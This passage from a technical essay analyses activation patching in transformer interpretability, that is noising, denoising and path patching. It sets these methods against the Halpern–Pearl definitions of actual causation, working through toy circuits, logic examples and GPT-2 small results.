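If the receiver is an input to another head, path patching fits AC2(aᵐ) less neatly. In the fourth pass, the sender is back at its clean value and only the receiver has changed. If each component is one variable, the pass is a but-for test of the receiver's input, not of the sender. The receiver need not take the alternative value on either prompt. Geiger and colleagues define such patches as recursive interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have under another patch. The Halpern–Pearl definitions allow this, since *x′* can be any value in the variable's range.

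To turn the same experiment into a test of the sender, we need separate variables for the paths that lead out of it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, show how to separate paths by copying parts of the network. In their example, a two-layer network computes

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*,

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the layers. The input *x* occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. They give each occurrence its own label:

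*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

If all four copies have the same value, the output is unchanged. To patch only the path that goes through both layers, the researcher sets *x*₃ to the corrupted input and leaves the other three copies at the clean input. We can do the same for a sender head by adding a variable for each path out of it. If we then noise the sender, let the chosen path vary, and freeze all the other paths at their clean values, we get the same output as in the fourth pass. In this more detailed model, the experiment does test AC2(aᵐ) for the sender.

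Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test claims about sets of paths. A researcher claims that some paths are important to a behaviour, keeps those on the clean input, and gives all the others the corrupted input. If the claim is right, the output should barely change. In the terms of AC2(aᵐ), *X* is the network's input and *W* contains the important paths at their clean values. The researcher predicts that this witness fails. If the effect event disappears on some prompt, the prediction is wrong for that prompt, and the input affects the event through a path the researcher had dismissed.

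### What follows from a flip, or from no flip

Suppose a researcher noises a single component, freezes others only at their clean values, and finds that the event disappears. The component is then a cause under the modified definition. AC1 holds because the event happened in the clean run, the patched run satisfies AC2(aᵐ), and AC3 holds automatically for a single variable. By Halpern's Theorem 2.3, the component is also a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, so the researcher doesn't need to run their sufficiency tests.

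This reasoning applies to one prompt, but Wang and colleagues averaged their path-patching results over more than 200 prompt pairs. It also applies to one component at a time, because a group of components would still have to satisfy AC3.

If the event still occurs, the researcher has ruled out only one witness, the combination of these frozen components and this alternative value. Every other choice of *W* still has to be tried, which can take many runs. In the worked example, a researcher who used a threshold of 1 and stopped after ordinary noising would wrongly conclude that *a* was not a cause.

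The alternative value matters too, because one corrupted prompt supplies only one of the values that *x′* may take. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts that ended in a number and a hyphen, which the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Patching head 5.6 with its value from a prompt containing a different number gave 88.0%, but using its value from a run with random noise added to the input gave 82.5%. They suspect that the head helps the model recognise that there is a number before the hyphen, which a prompt with a different number would not change. These figures are averages, but on a single prompt too, a component can be a cause even if patching in its value from the chosen corrupted prompt does not change the output.

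We can avoid the second difficulty by asking only whether the component's clean value made a difference compared with its value on one particular corrupted prompt. Then *x′* is fixed and we only have to search over *W*. Heimersheim and Nanda advise choosing the corrupted prompt according to what one wants to trace, which fits this narrower question well.

Even if every clean-value witness fails, the component may still be part of a cause together with others. It may also be a cause under the 2001 or 2005 definition.

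### How the threshold changes the verdict

In the worked example, moving the threshold from 1 to 2.5 turned *a* into a but-for cause without any change to the network. The verdict in Halpern's river example also changes with the threshold. Two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms instead of 80, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 kilograms are enough, neither company alone is a cause under the modified definition, but the two together are.

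For a fixed alternative value of a network component, let *L* be the lowest lead that noising the component produces under any choice of other components to freeze at their clean values. If *L* is below the clean lead, the component is a cause under the modified definition at every threshold from *L* up to, but not including, the clean lead. In the worked example, *L* is 0 and the clean lead is 3, so *a* is a cause at every threshold from 0 up to 3. Ordinary noising shows this for thresholds from 2 up to 3, but for those from 0 up to 2 we have to freeze *b*. At thresholds below 0, neither run removes the event.

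Ordinary noising therefore gives only an upper limit on *L*. A further run with different frozen components can lower that limit but not raise it. If researchers publish the lead from each run, readers can choose their own threshold and check whether any run removed the event.

### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

We can freeze *b* only if it is a variable in the causal model. Suppose we leave it out by substituting *b* = *a* into the equation for the lead, which becomes *m* = 3*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = *a* + 2. The lead is still 3 in the clean run and 2 when we noise *a*. But we can no longer produce the run with a lead of 0, so with a threshold of 1, *a* is no longer a cause.

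Geiger and colleagues use "marginalisation" to mean removing a variable and connecting its inputs directly to the variables it affects. Wang and colleagues in effect marginalised the MLPs by freezing heads but letting the MLPs recompute in every run, so they could not detect a dependence that appears only when an MLP is frozen.

In a similar case from Halpern, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train along the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If two variables instead record whether the train took the left track and whether it took the right, we can freeze "the train did not take the left track" and undo the flip. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip becomes a cause. Halpern suggests setting this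 witness aside because it is abnormal for a train not to take the left track when the switch points to it.

Splitting a component's effect into separate paths can have the same result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider a network in which one path carries a signal to the output and another carries roughly its negative. Patching either path alone changes the output, but patching both changes almost nothing. If the component is a variable but its paths are not, noising it may leave the event intact. If the paths are also variables, we can hold the second path at its clean value, and noising the component may then remove the event.

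Researchers routinely make such choices. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide layers into heads, text into tokens, and activations into a part in some subspace and a remainder. None of these divisions changes what the network computes. Wang and colleagues treat a head at one token position as the basic unit, and their 26 heads account for 1.1% of the head-and-position pairs. So patching a head at every position changes several of their variables at once.

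If we add variables to a model without changing the relations among the existing ones, a single component that is a cause under the modified definition remains one, because any witness that worked before still works. By Theorem 2.3, it also remains a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. But the new variables may provide a witness for a component that previously had none. A flip with clean values therefore holds up when we add such variables, whereas a failure to find one might not.

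This stability depends on freezing the other components at their clean values. Halpern showed in 2014 that, under the 2005 definition, adding variables can switch a verdict between cause and non-cause infinitely often, even if the old relations stay the same. If the definition also takes into account how normal each situation is, a verdict can change from cause to non-cause but not back.

If we replace a component with its parts instead of adding variables around it, the component is no longer a variable in the model, so it can't be a cause. When noising a whole MLP removes the event, changing all of its neurons in the same way does too, so some minimal set of those neurons is a cause. That set may contain one neuron or thousands, and we can't tell how many from the run that noised the whole MLP.

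## What does denoising test when other components stay at their corrupted values?

If the clean prompt is the context, a denoising run checks part of AC2(b), the sufficiency condition in the 2001 and 2005 definitions. If the patch restores the clean answer, the component has passed one of the runs that those definitions require, and they usually require many. The run does not test the component under the modified definition, because the rest of the network holds values that did not occur on the clean prompt.

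Suppose a researcher denoises the layer-10 MLP in the landmark example. Components that the patch can't affect keep their Louvre values, and components downstream of the MLP recompute. To use this run as evidence about why "Rome" scored above "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt, we first have to describe it within the Colosseum context.

### Writing the prompt change as an intervention

A denoising run starts from a different prompt, but Halpern and Pearl do not let a contingency change the context. We therefore treat the change of prompt as an intervention on inside variables, as we did when setting up the causal model.

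Heimersheim and Nanda describe a version of denoising that needs no corrupted prompt. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the clean prompt, which damages the answer, and then restores chosen activations to see which of them bring the answer back. The corrupted run is then an intervention on the embeddings.

When there is a separate corrupted prompt, we only need to change the notation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that an input and an intervention together fix every value in a network. In its example, a small network receives the input [0, 1] and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting one hidden value to 1.34 instead of −0.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) uses similar notation, in which denoising takes the corrupted prompt as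 the base input and the clean prompt as the counterfactual input.

Let *P* stand for the prompt tokens and *p′* for their corrupted values. If we set every token by intervention, the context no longer affects the network. Running the model on the corrupted prompt with *X* at its clean value *x* is therefore the same as intervening with [*P* ← *p′*, *X* ← *x*] in the clean context. Geiger and colleagues note that some authors treat inputs as outside variables. Under that convention, we can add an inside variable for each token that copies its value, and intervene on the copies.

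We also have to decide what belongs in *W*, the set of frozen variables. The simplest choice is the prompt alone. Every component that isn't downstream of *X* then computes its corrupted value from the corrupted prompt. Alternatively, we can add all of those components to *W* and freeze them at the same corrupted values. The denoising run is the same in both cases, but the definitions require different additional runs for each choice.

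The 2001 definition is never harder to satisfy with the larger *W*, because only *X* and the variables downstream of *X* remain in *Z*, so AC2(b) requires fewer resets. In the appendix to their 2005 paper, Halpern and Pearl prove the related result that we can always take the variables in *Z* to lie on paths from the candidate to the effect. From here on, *W* contains the prompt and every component not downstream of *X*, unless stated otherwise.

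In denoising, the corrupted prompt determines the frozen values of the other components. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, observes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The study uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct answer for another and one that swaps its content. Each kind gives different frozen values *w*, so restoring a component's clean value may recover the answer under one kind of corruption but not the other.

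### What the corrupted and denoised runs check

AC2(a) requires [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ. If *x′* and *w* are the corrupted values, this describes the corrupted run. The researcher chose the corrupted prompt because the effect event does not happen there, so AC2(a) holds before any patching. It holds for every component, including those with no influence on the answer, so it provides no evidence about *X* in particular.

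Denoising tests the sufficiency condition, AC2(b), which requires φ to return when we set *X* back to *x* and keep *W* at *w*. If we reset nothing else, *Z′* is empty and the condition is [*X* ← *x*, *W* ← *w*] φ, which the denoising run checks. The choice of prompts already guarantees AC2(a). In noising with clean frozen values, the patched run tests AC2(a) instead, and sufficiency holds automatically.

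In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use causal mediation analysis and divide the network in the same way. They call the routes that carry information around a component its bypass. Every component in a transformer has one, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it. They prove that denoising measures the effect through the component while the bypass stays on the corrupted input. In Halpern–Pearl terms, the corrupted values in *W* keep the bypass corrupted.

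The modified definition does not allow this background as a witness, because it requires the variables in *W* to keep their actual values. Some components, such as one that responds only to the sentence being English, may have the same output on both prompts, so freezing them at their corrupted values is harmless. But the landmark token differs between the prompts, and so do the outputs of the components that respond to it.

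The corrupted run does have a use under the modified definition. If we take the whole prompt as the candidate cause, [*P* ← *p′*] ¬φ is a but-for test, and the corrupted run passes it. By AC3, some minimal set of the changed tokens is then a cause of the answer. In the landmark example, that set is the landmark's name, which we already knew was a cause before examining the network's internals.

### The runs that remain

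After a successful denoising run, the 2001 definition still requires the rest of AC2(b). For every subset of the downstream components, we keep *X* clean and *W* corrupted, restore that subset to its clean values, and check that the event still happens.

Restoring more of the clean run could remove the clean answer, because the denoised component may work by pushing a later component to a value it didn't have in the clean run. If we return the later component to its clean value, the answer may disappear again. These runs therefore check whether the patch restores the answer by a route that was not active on the clean prompt.

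In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 9 has 27 heads and MLPs downstream. Restoring these in every combination takes 2²⁷ runs, or about 134 million, and the ordinary denoising run is one of them. If we had put only the prompt in *W*, we would also have to restore the other heads and MLPs in every combination, which gives 2¹⁵⁵ runs in total. We can skip any run that restores only components that already have their clean values, but this may not reduce the number of runs much.

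A quicker way to satisfy the 2001 definition is to denoise the head and freeze all 27 downstream components at their corrupted values, so that the head can affect the logits only directly. If heads, MLPs, tokens and logits are the only variables, *Z* then contains just the head and the logits. Resetting the logits to their clean values trivially restores the event, so AC2(b) requires no further runs. If the answer returns in this run, the head is a cause under the 2001 definition.

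The 2005 definition is stricter because AC2(bᵘ) also requires φ to hold when we corrupt only some of the variables in *W* and let the others respond. Many of these runs are duplicates, because an upstream component that we release while the prompt stays corrupted computes its corrupted value anyway. New results come from releasing downstream components that we had frozen, or from returning some or all of the prompt to its clean state.

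If the whole prompt is clean, the run amounts to noising some of the other components while holding *X* at its clean value. Under the 2005 definition, the answer must stay the same whichever group of components in *W* is noised. An existing noising result may therefore rule the witness out. Suppose the layer-10 MLP restores "Rome" on the Louvre prompt, but noising a head in the same layer that does not feed into the MLP removes "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt. The head is in *W* and counts as a group by itself, so AC2(bᵘ) fails for this witness.

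We can also corrupt only part of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a higher logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean output already reflects the clean values of everything before it. They suggest corrupting only "Nobel" or only "Peace" to find out which word each component depends on. If we hold the neuron at its clean value, these runs are among those that AC2(bᵘ) requires us to check. The neuron passes them because nothing else in the circuit then affects the answer.

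If *W* contains a single variable, the 2001 and 2005 conditions require the same runs, because the only smaller subset of *W* is the empty one, and the network returns to its clean run when nothing is corrupted. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) corrupts one input position at a time. If *W* contains only that token, a component that passes AC2(b) also passes AC2(bᵘ), although AC2(b) then requires many more resets.

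The following table lists the run types. "Corrupted" and "clean" refer to the values that each variable takes in the two unpatched runs.

| Candidate *X* | Other variables | Experiment | Clause checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All clean | Clean run | AC1 |
| Corrupted | Nothing frozen, or some components frozen clean | Noising | AC2(aᵐ), and therefore AC2(a) |
| Corrupted | *W* frozen at a mixture of clean and corrupted values | Noising several components | AC2(a) |
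| Corrupted | All of *W* corrupted, including the prompt | Corrupted run | AC2(a) |
| Clean | All of *W* corrupted, the rest responding | Denoising | AC2(b) with *Z′* empty |
| Clean | All of *W* corrupted, some of *Z* restored to clean | Denoising with further components restored | The rest of AC2(b) |
| Clean | Part of *W* corrupted, the rest of *W* responding, any of *Z* restored to clean | Partial corruption | AC2(bᵘ) |

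Noising several components can also test AC2(aᵐ), but the candidate cause is then the whole set. If a researcher noises two heads and the answer disappears, the pair satisfies AC2(aᵐ). To use the same run to test the first head alone, we have to place the second in *W* at its corrupted value, which only the 2001 and 2005 definitions allow.

### A restored answer without a cause

The example that led Halpern and Pearl to update their definition shows what can go wrong if we stop at the denoising run. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, C loads and fires another gun, and the prisoner dies. If *D* is 1 when the prisoner dies, then *D* = (*A* and *B*) or *C*, and the actual values of *A*, *B* and *C* are 1, 0 and 1. Halpern considers it clear that C's shot caused the death and that A's loading did not.

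We can treat this as the clean run and add a corrupted run that reverses all three values. In the corrupted run, A does not load the gun, B pulls the trigger, and C does nothing, so the prisoner survives.

| Run | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise *A* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise *A* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupt *C* only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

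Noising A doesn't prevent the death, because C still shoots the prisoner. Denoising A restores the death, because the gun B fires is now loaded. The prisoner is killed by C's gun in the clean run and by B's gun in the denoised run. B's gun kills the prisoner in neither original run; it does so in the denoised run because that run combines A's action from the clean run with B's action from the corrupted run.

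Under the 2001 definition, *A* is a cause. We take *W* = {*B*, *C*} and hold *B* at 1 and *C* at 0. The corrupted run satisfies AC2(a) and the denoised run satisfies AC2(b). The only other variable in *Z* is *D*, and resetting it to 1 makes no difference.

The 2005 definition also requires that the prisoner die when A loads the gun and we corrupt only *C*, leaving *B* at its actual value of 0. The last row of the table shows that the prisoner survives, so AC2(bᵘ) fails. No other witness works, because the death depends on *A* only when *B* is 1 and *C* is 0. The modified definition rejects *A* more directly, because it allows us to freeze *B* only at 0, and then loading the gun never matters. *C* is a cause under all three definitions, since noising *C* alone saves the prisoner.

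Whether a witness satisfies AC2(b) depends on which variables are in *W*. Suppose a prompt sets all three actions, and we put only the prompt in *W*. AC2(b) then requires that the prisoner still die when we restore *B* to 0 and leave the prompt corrupted. The prisoner survives, so this witness fails even under the 2001 definition. That definition still counts *A* as a cause, because it needs only one witness, and the one with *B* and *C* in *W* succeeds.

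The first four runs in the table do not distinguish this case from ordinary redundancy. In the forest fire example, either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, and neither occurs in the corrupted run. For the lightning, the clean, corrupted, noised and denoised results are fire, no fire, fire and fire, which is the same pattern as for *A*. But the lightning is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions and part of a cause under the modified one, while *A* is not part of a cause under the modified definition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine the same four runs into a score for the interaction between a component and its bypass. With outcomes coded as 1 and 0, that score is −1 in both cases.

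The fifth run does distinguish the two cases. The forest still burns when the match is removed and the lightning is left in place, but the prisoner lives when C's shot is removed and A's loading is left in place.

A network could contain the same structure. Suppose head A writes the landmark's country into the residual stream on both prompts, and head B can turn a country into a city if it attends to the right position. On the Colosseum prompt, B attends elsewhere and an MLP, C, supplies "Rome". On the Louvre prompt, B attends to the right position and reads "France". If a researcher denoises A, B reads "Italy" instead and produces "Rome". The patch restores the clean answer, even though no component used A's output on the clean prompt.

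*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, which studies models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps in hidden activations instead of words, treats a restored answer as a sign that the model depends on the information in the patched activation. That may be true of the activations in the study, but restoration doesn't establish it. In the gun example, the information in *A* is enough to produce the outcome against the corrupted background, but the clean run doesn't need it. Noising the patched activation would test the need directly, although something else might compensate.

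### How a finer model exposes the problem

Halpern describes a way to get the intuitive verdict from the 2001 definition by adding a variable, *F*, to the gun example. *F* stands for "B fires a loaded gun" and equals 1 when *A* and *B* are both 1. The prisoner dies if *F* or *C* is 1. In the clean run, *F* is 0.

Since *F* is downstream of *A*, it belongs in *Z*, and AC2(b) requires a run in which we denoise *A* and restore *F* to its clean value of 0. The prisoner survives in this run, so the witness fails. Moving *F* into *W* also fails. If we freeze *F* at 0, the outcome depends only on *C*, and if we freeze it at 1, the prisoner dies whatever *A* does. With *F* in the model, *A* is not a cause under any of the three definitions.

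In the network version, *F* would be the city that head B writes into the residual stream. On the Colosseum prompt, B writes no city. If the researcher denoises A while holding B's output at its clean value, "Rome" does not return. This extra run, which requires treating B's output as a variable, shows that the restored answer came through a route that was inactive on the clean prompt. The researcher can't do this run if the causal model has a variable only for where B attends and merges B's output into the equation for the logits.

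Halpern proves that we can always repair the 2001 definition in this way, but his proof uses less natural variables. For each unwanted witness, he adds a variable that equals 1 only when the candidate has its actual value and every variable in *W* has its frozen value. In patching terms, this variable is 1 in the denoised run and 0 in the clean run, and resetting it to 0 in the denoised run removes the effect. A network may contain something similar, such as B's output, but it need not.

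### When the further runs succeed

In the gun example, the denoising result no longer holds once we do the remaining runs, but it can still hold in the example from the section on noising. The lead of "Rome" in that example was 3*a* + 2(1 − *b*) + *r*, where *b* copies *a* and *r* is the contribution of the rest of the network, which we can treat as a single variable. The value of *r* is 0 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted prompt.

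| Run on the corrupted prompt | *a* | *b* | Lead | Exceeds −1.5? | Exceeds 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | −2 | No | No |
| Denoise *a*, let *b* respond | 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | No |
| Denoise *a*, freeze *b* at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary denoising of *a* restores the event that the lead exceeds −1.5, meaning that "Rome" is ahead or trails by less than 1.5. Restoring *b* to its clean value of 1 changes nothing, because *b* already has that value in the denoised run. Leaving *r* clean gives a lead of 3. The event therefore occurs in every run that AC2(b) and AC2(bᵘ) require, and *a* is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions.

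Under the modified definition, *a* is not a cause of this event by itself, because the earlier runs showed that noising *a* with clean frozen values never brings the lead below 0. But *a* is part of a cause. Changing both *a* and *r* to their corrupted values lowers the lead to −2. Changing *r* alone gives −1, so the pair is minimal. Denoising finds a real contributor that noising with clean frozen values misses at this threshold.

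With a threshold of 0, ordinary denoising fails because *b* switches on and removes part of the gain. Freezing *b* at its corrupted value restores the answer, which satisfies the 2001 definition. The 2005 definition also requires the answer to hold when *b* is released and *r* stays corrupted, but the lead then drops back to −1. The corrupted background is therefore a witness under the 2001 definition but not under the 2005 one. At this threshold, *a* is still a cause under all three definitions, because noising it with *b* frozen at its clean value lowers the lead to exactly 0.

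### When denoising does not restore the answer

If the event does not return in the denoising run, AC2(b) fails for this choice of *W*, *w* and *x′*, and no further subsets need checking. This rules out one witness under both earlier definitions, but the component may still be a cause, since its effect may depend on other components having their clean values too.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-2 small heads that process repeated names. Nine heads detect a repeated name or pass information about it to later heads. When the researchers ranked all 144 heads by average noising effect, these nine were in the top 26. The nine ranked between 19th and 139th by denoising effect, and only head 5.5 stayed in the top 26, with an effect of 0.020. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name for this mechanism to process, and restoring one head's output does not restore the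 outputs of the others.

These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, so they do not show which heads were causes on any one prompt. But if noising one of these heads removes the answer on a particular prompt, the head is a but-for cause there under all three definitions, even if denoising it has no effect.

### Taking the corrupted run as the context

So far we have asked why the clean answer appeared on the clean prompt. We can also ask why it did not appear on the corrupted prompt. The corrupted run is then the context, its values are the actual values, and the effect event is that "Rome" does not score above "Paris".

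The candidate cause also changes to the MLP having its Louvre output, with the Colosseum output as the alternative value. If denoising the MLP makes "Rome" score above "Paris", the event no longer occurs, so the MLP's Louvre output is a but-for cause of the absence of "Rome". By Halpern's Proposition 2.2, it is then a cause under all three definitions, and no sufficiency runs remain to be done.

Noising changes roles in the same way when we ask about the corrupted prompt. A noising run then puts the candidate's actual value in a non-actual background, so it is one of the runs for AC2(b).

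| Result | Why did the answer appear on the clean prompt? | Why was it absent on the corrupted prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Noising removes the answer | AC2(aᵐ) | AC2(b) with *Z′* empty |
| Denoising restores the answer | AC2(b) with *Z′* empty | AC2(aᵐ) |

The gun example makes sense under this second reading. In the corrupted run, B pulled the trigger of an empty gun and C did nothing, so the prisoner survived. The denoising run shows that the prisoner would have died if A had loaded the gun, so A's failure to load it was a but-for cause of the survival. It would be a mistake to conclude that A's loading caused the death in the clean run, where B never fired.

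The change of context also explains why, in *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues freeze downstream components at their values on the prompt the run starts from. If we take that prompt as the context for each run, the frozen values are actual values, so the run has the form that AC2(aᵐ) requires. The event to be explained still differs between noising and denoising.

Freezing components at their values from the starting prompt also isolates the effect of the patch. Holding a component at its corrupted value changes nothing in the corrupted run, so any difference from that baseline comes from the patch. If the researcher instead froze a later head at its clean value during denoising, that head might produce "Rome" by itself. The answer would then return whether or not the MLP was patched, and the researcher would need another run, with the head clean and the MLP corrupted, to check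 whether the head alone restored it.

In the numerical example, denoising *a* with *b* frozen at 0 raises the lead from −2 to 1. This is a complete test for the corrupted prompt, and it shows that the corrupted value of *a* was a cause of the lead not exceeding 0, with *b* as the witness. For the clean prompt, the same run is only one instance of AC2(b), and its witness fails under the 2005 definition once we let *b* respond.

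## What do the two directions find when components are jointly needed or redundant?

If an answer needs several components at once, noising them one at a time finds them all, and denoising them one at a time finds none. If each component can produce the answer without the others, the reverse holds. If any two of three components are enough, neither method finds any of them, although all three are causes under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. A researcher then has to patch several components at the same time.

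### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit of three components, *A*, *B* and *C*, inside a larger network. Only *C* feeds the output. In the AND version, *C* is active if both *A* and *B* are. In the OR version, *C* is active if at least one of them is. We write 1 for a component's clean value and 0 for its corrupted value. The effect event is that the model gives the clean answer, which it does when *C* is 1.

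| Circuit | Component | Noising it alone | Denoising it alone | 2001 and 2005 definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | *A* | Removes the answer | No change | Cause | Cause |
| AND | *B* | Removes the answer | No change | Cause | Cause |
| AND | *C* | Removes the answer | Restores the answer | Cause | Cause |
| OR | *A* | No change | Restores the answer | Cause | Part of a cause, with *B* |
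| OR | *B* | No change | Restores the answer | Cause | Part of a cause, with *A* |
| OR | *C* | Removes the answer | Restores the answer | Cause | Cause |

In the AND circuit, *A* and *B* are but-for causes, so one noising run for each is enough to show that it is a cause under all three definitions. Denoising *A* doesn't change the output because *B* stays at 0, but this rules out only one witness.

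The OR circuit has the same structure as the forest fire that either lightning or a match could start. Noising *A* changes nothing because *B* stays at 1. Denoising *A* restores the answer, which agrees with the 2001 and 2005 definitions, under which *A* is a cause. Those definitions also require further runs, but none can fail here because *A* at 1 is enough for the answer whatever the value of *B*.

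The same shortcut works in any monotone circuit, meaning one where changing a component from its corrupted value to its clean value never removes the answer. After a successful denoising run, the remaining runs for AC2(b) and AC2(bᵘ) only move more components towards their clean values, so the answer stays. The gun example was not monotone, because returning B to its clean value could save the prisoner.

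Under the modified definition, *A* and *B* in the OR circuit are a cause only together, like the lightning and the match, so a researcher has to noise both in the same run. Freezing other components at their clean values reveals no further causes, because in a monotone circuit it can only help preserve the answer.

### When any two of three components are enough

Now suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* all feed the output directly, and that the model gives the clean answer if at least two of them are 1.

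| Run | *A* | *B* | *C* | Clean answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Noise *A* | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Noise *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Noise *A* and *B* | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Denoise *A* | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Noising one component leaves the other two at 1, so the answer doesn't change. Denoising one component leaves the other two at 0, so the answer isn't restored. The components are symmetric, so no single patch in either direction changes the outcome.

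Each component is nevertheless a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. To show this for *A*, we freeze *B* at 0 and *C* at 1. The answer is then absent with *A* at 0, as AC2(a) requires, and present with *A* at 1, as AC2(b) requires. The 2005 definition also requires the answer to remain present if we release *B*, and it does, because releasing *B* returns the network to its clean run. Neither ordinary noising nor ordinary denoising can produce this witness, because it combines a corrupted value for *B* with a clean value for *C*. A researcher can produce it by noising *B* and then comparing runs with and without noising *A*.

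Under the modified definition, each of the three pairs is a cause. For example, noising *A* and *B* together removes the answer, but noising either alone does not. All three components are not a cause, because noising any two is enough to remove the answer.

Halpern discusses a similar example from Jonathan Livengood, in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each of the 17 supporters is a cause of the victory. Under the modified definition, any eight of them together form a cause, because switching eight votes to the other candidate makes the result 9–10, while switching seven leaves a 10–9 win.

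Simple addition can produce this structure. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference in favor of "Rome", nothing else contributes, and the threshold is 3. The logit difference in the clean run is 6. Noising one head lowers it to 4, and denoising one head in the corrupted run raises it from 0 to 2, so no single patch crosses the threshold. But patching any one head still changes the logit difference by 2, whether we noise or denoise it. Single patches fail to identify these causes only because we turned the logit difference into a yes-or-no event.

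If the model's output switches between two levels, the scores don't help either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate the interaction score in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by adding the clean and corrupted results and subtracting the noised and denoised ones. With outcomes coded as 1 and 0, the score is 1 for each input of the AND circuit and −1 for each input of the OR circuit. For each input of the two-out-of-three circuit it is 0, the same as for a component that does nothing.

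### What minimality requires of a set

When a researcher noises a group of components and the answer disappears, the group satisfies AC2(aᵐ). It is a cause only if it is also minimal, as AC3 requires. To show that a group of ten components is minimal, the researcher would have to rule out every possible witness for each of its 1,022 smaller non-empty subsets.

In a monotone circuit, ten runs are enough to check whether a group of ten is minimal. In each run, the researcher leaves a different member clean and noises the other nine. If the answer returns every time, the group is minimal, because any smaller subset lies within one of these groups of nine. If the answer stays absent with some member clean, the researcher can drop that member and continue with the rest. This always ends in a minimal set, but the order of the tests can affect which one. For example, if the answer appears when *A*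 and *B* are both 1 or when *C* is 1, a researcher who starts with all three and drops *A* first ends with *B* and *C*, while one who drops *B* first ends with *A* and *C*.

The quick check can fail if the circuit is not monotone. Suppose three components are all 1, and the answer appears when an odd number of them are 1. Noising all three removes the answer. Noising any two leaves one component at 1, so the answer still appears and the group of three passes the quick check. But noising just one leaves two at 1, which removes the answer. Each component is therefore a but-for cause, and the group of three fails AC3.

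Published circuits usually don't meet this standard. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether a circuit is enough for the behaviour and don't claim to have found the smallest one. Noising a whole circuit can show that it contains a cause, but not that every component in it is part of one.

### How noising sets and denoising sets determine each other

We call a group of components a noising set if noising all of them together removes the answer, and a denoising set if denoising all of them together restores it. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. If the circuit is monotone and our list of components covers everything through which the prompt affects the answer, then the minimal noising sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal denoising sets, and vice versa.

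We can derive this from the patched runs in three steps:

1. Noising a set *S* gives the same run as denoising every component outside *S*. In both cases, *S* has corrupted values and everything else has clean values. So *S* is a noising set exactly when the components outside it do not form a denoising set.
2. Every noising set *S* shares a member with every denoising set *T*. If they shared none, *T* would lie entirely outside *S*. Since *T* restores the answer and the circuit is monotone, the whole group outside *S* would restore it too. By step 1, *S* would then not be a noising set.
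3. Any set *S* that shares a member with every denoising set is a noising set. *S* shares no member with the group outside it, so that group can't be a denoising set. By step 1, *S* is a noising set.

The noising sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the denoising sets. A set that hits every minimal denoising set hits all of them, because every denoising set contains a minimal one. The same argument with the two directions swapped proves the other half.

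| The answer appears if | Minimal denoising sets | Minimal noising sets |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* are 1 | {*A*, *B*} | {*A*}, {*B*} |
| *A* or *B* is 1 | {*A*}, {*B*} | {*A*, *B*} |
| At least two of *A*, *B* and *C* are 1 | {*A*, *B*}, {*A*, *C*}, {*B*, *C*} | {*A*, *B*}, {*A*, *C*}, {*B*, *C*} |
| *A* and *B* are 1, or *C* is 1 | {*A*, *B*}, {*C*} | {*A*, *C*}, {*B*, *C*} |

Single-component patching finds only the sets with one member, but its results also narrow down the larger sets. If denoising *A* alone restores the answer, every noising set must contain *A*, so a search for joint noising effects can start with *A*. Likewise, every denoising set must contain *A* if noising *A* alone removes the answer.

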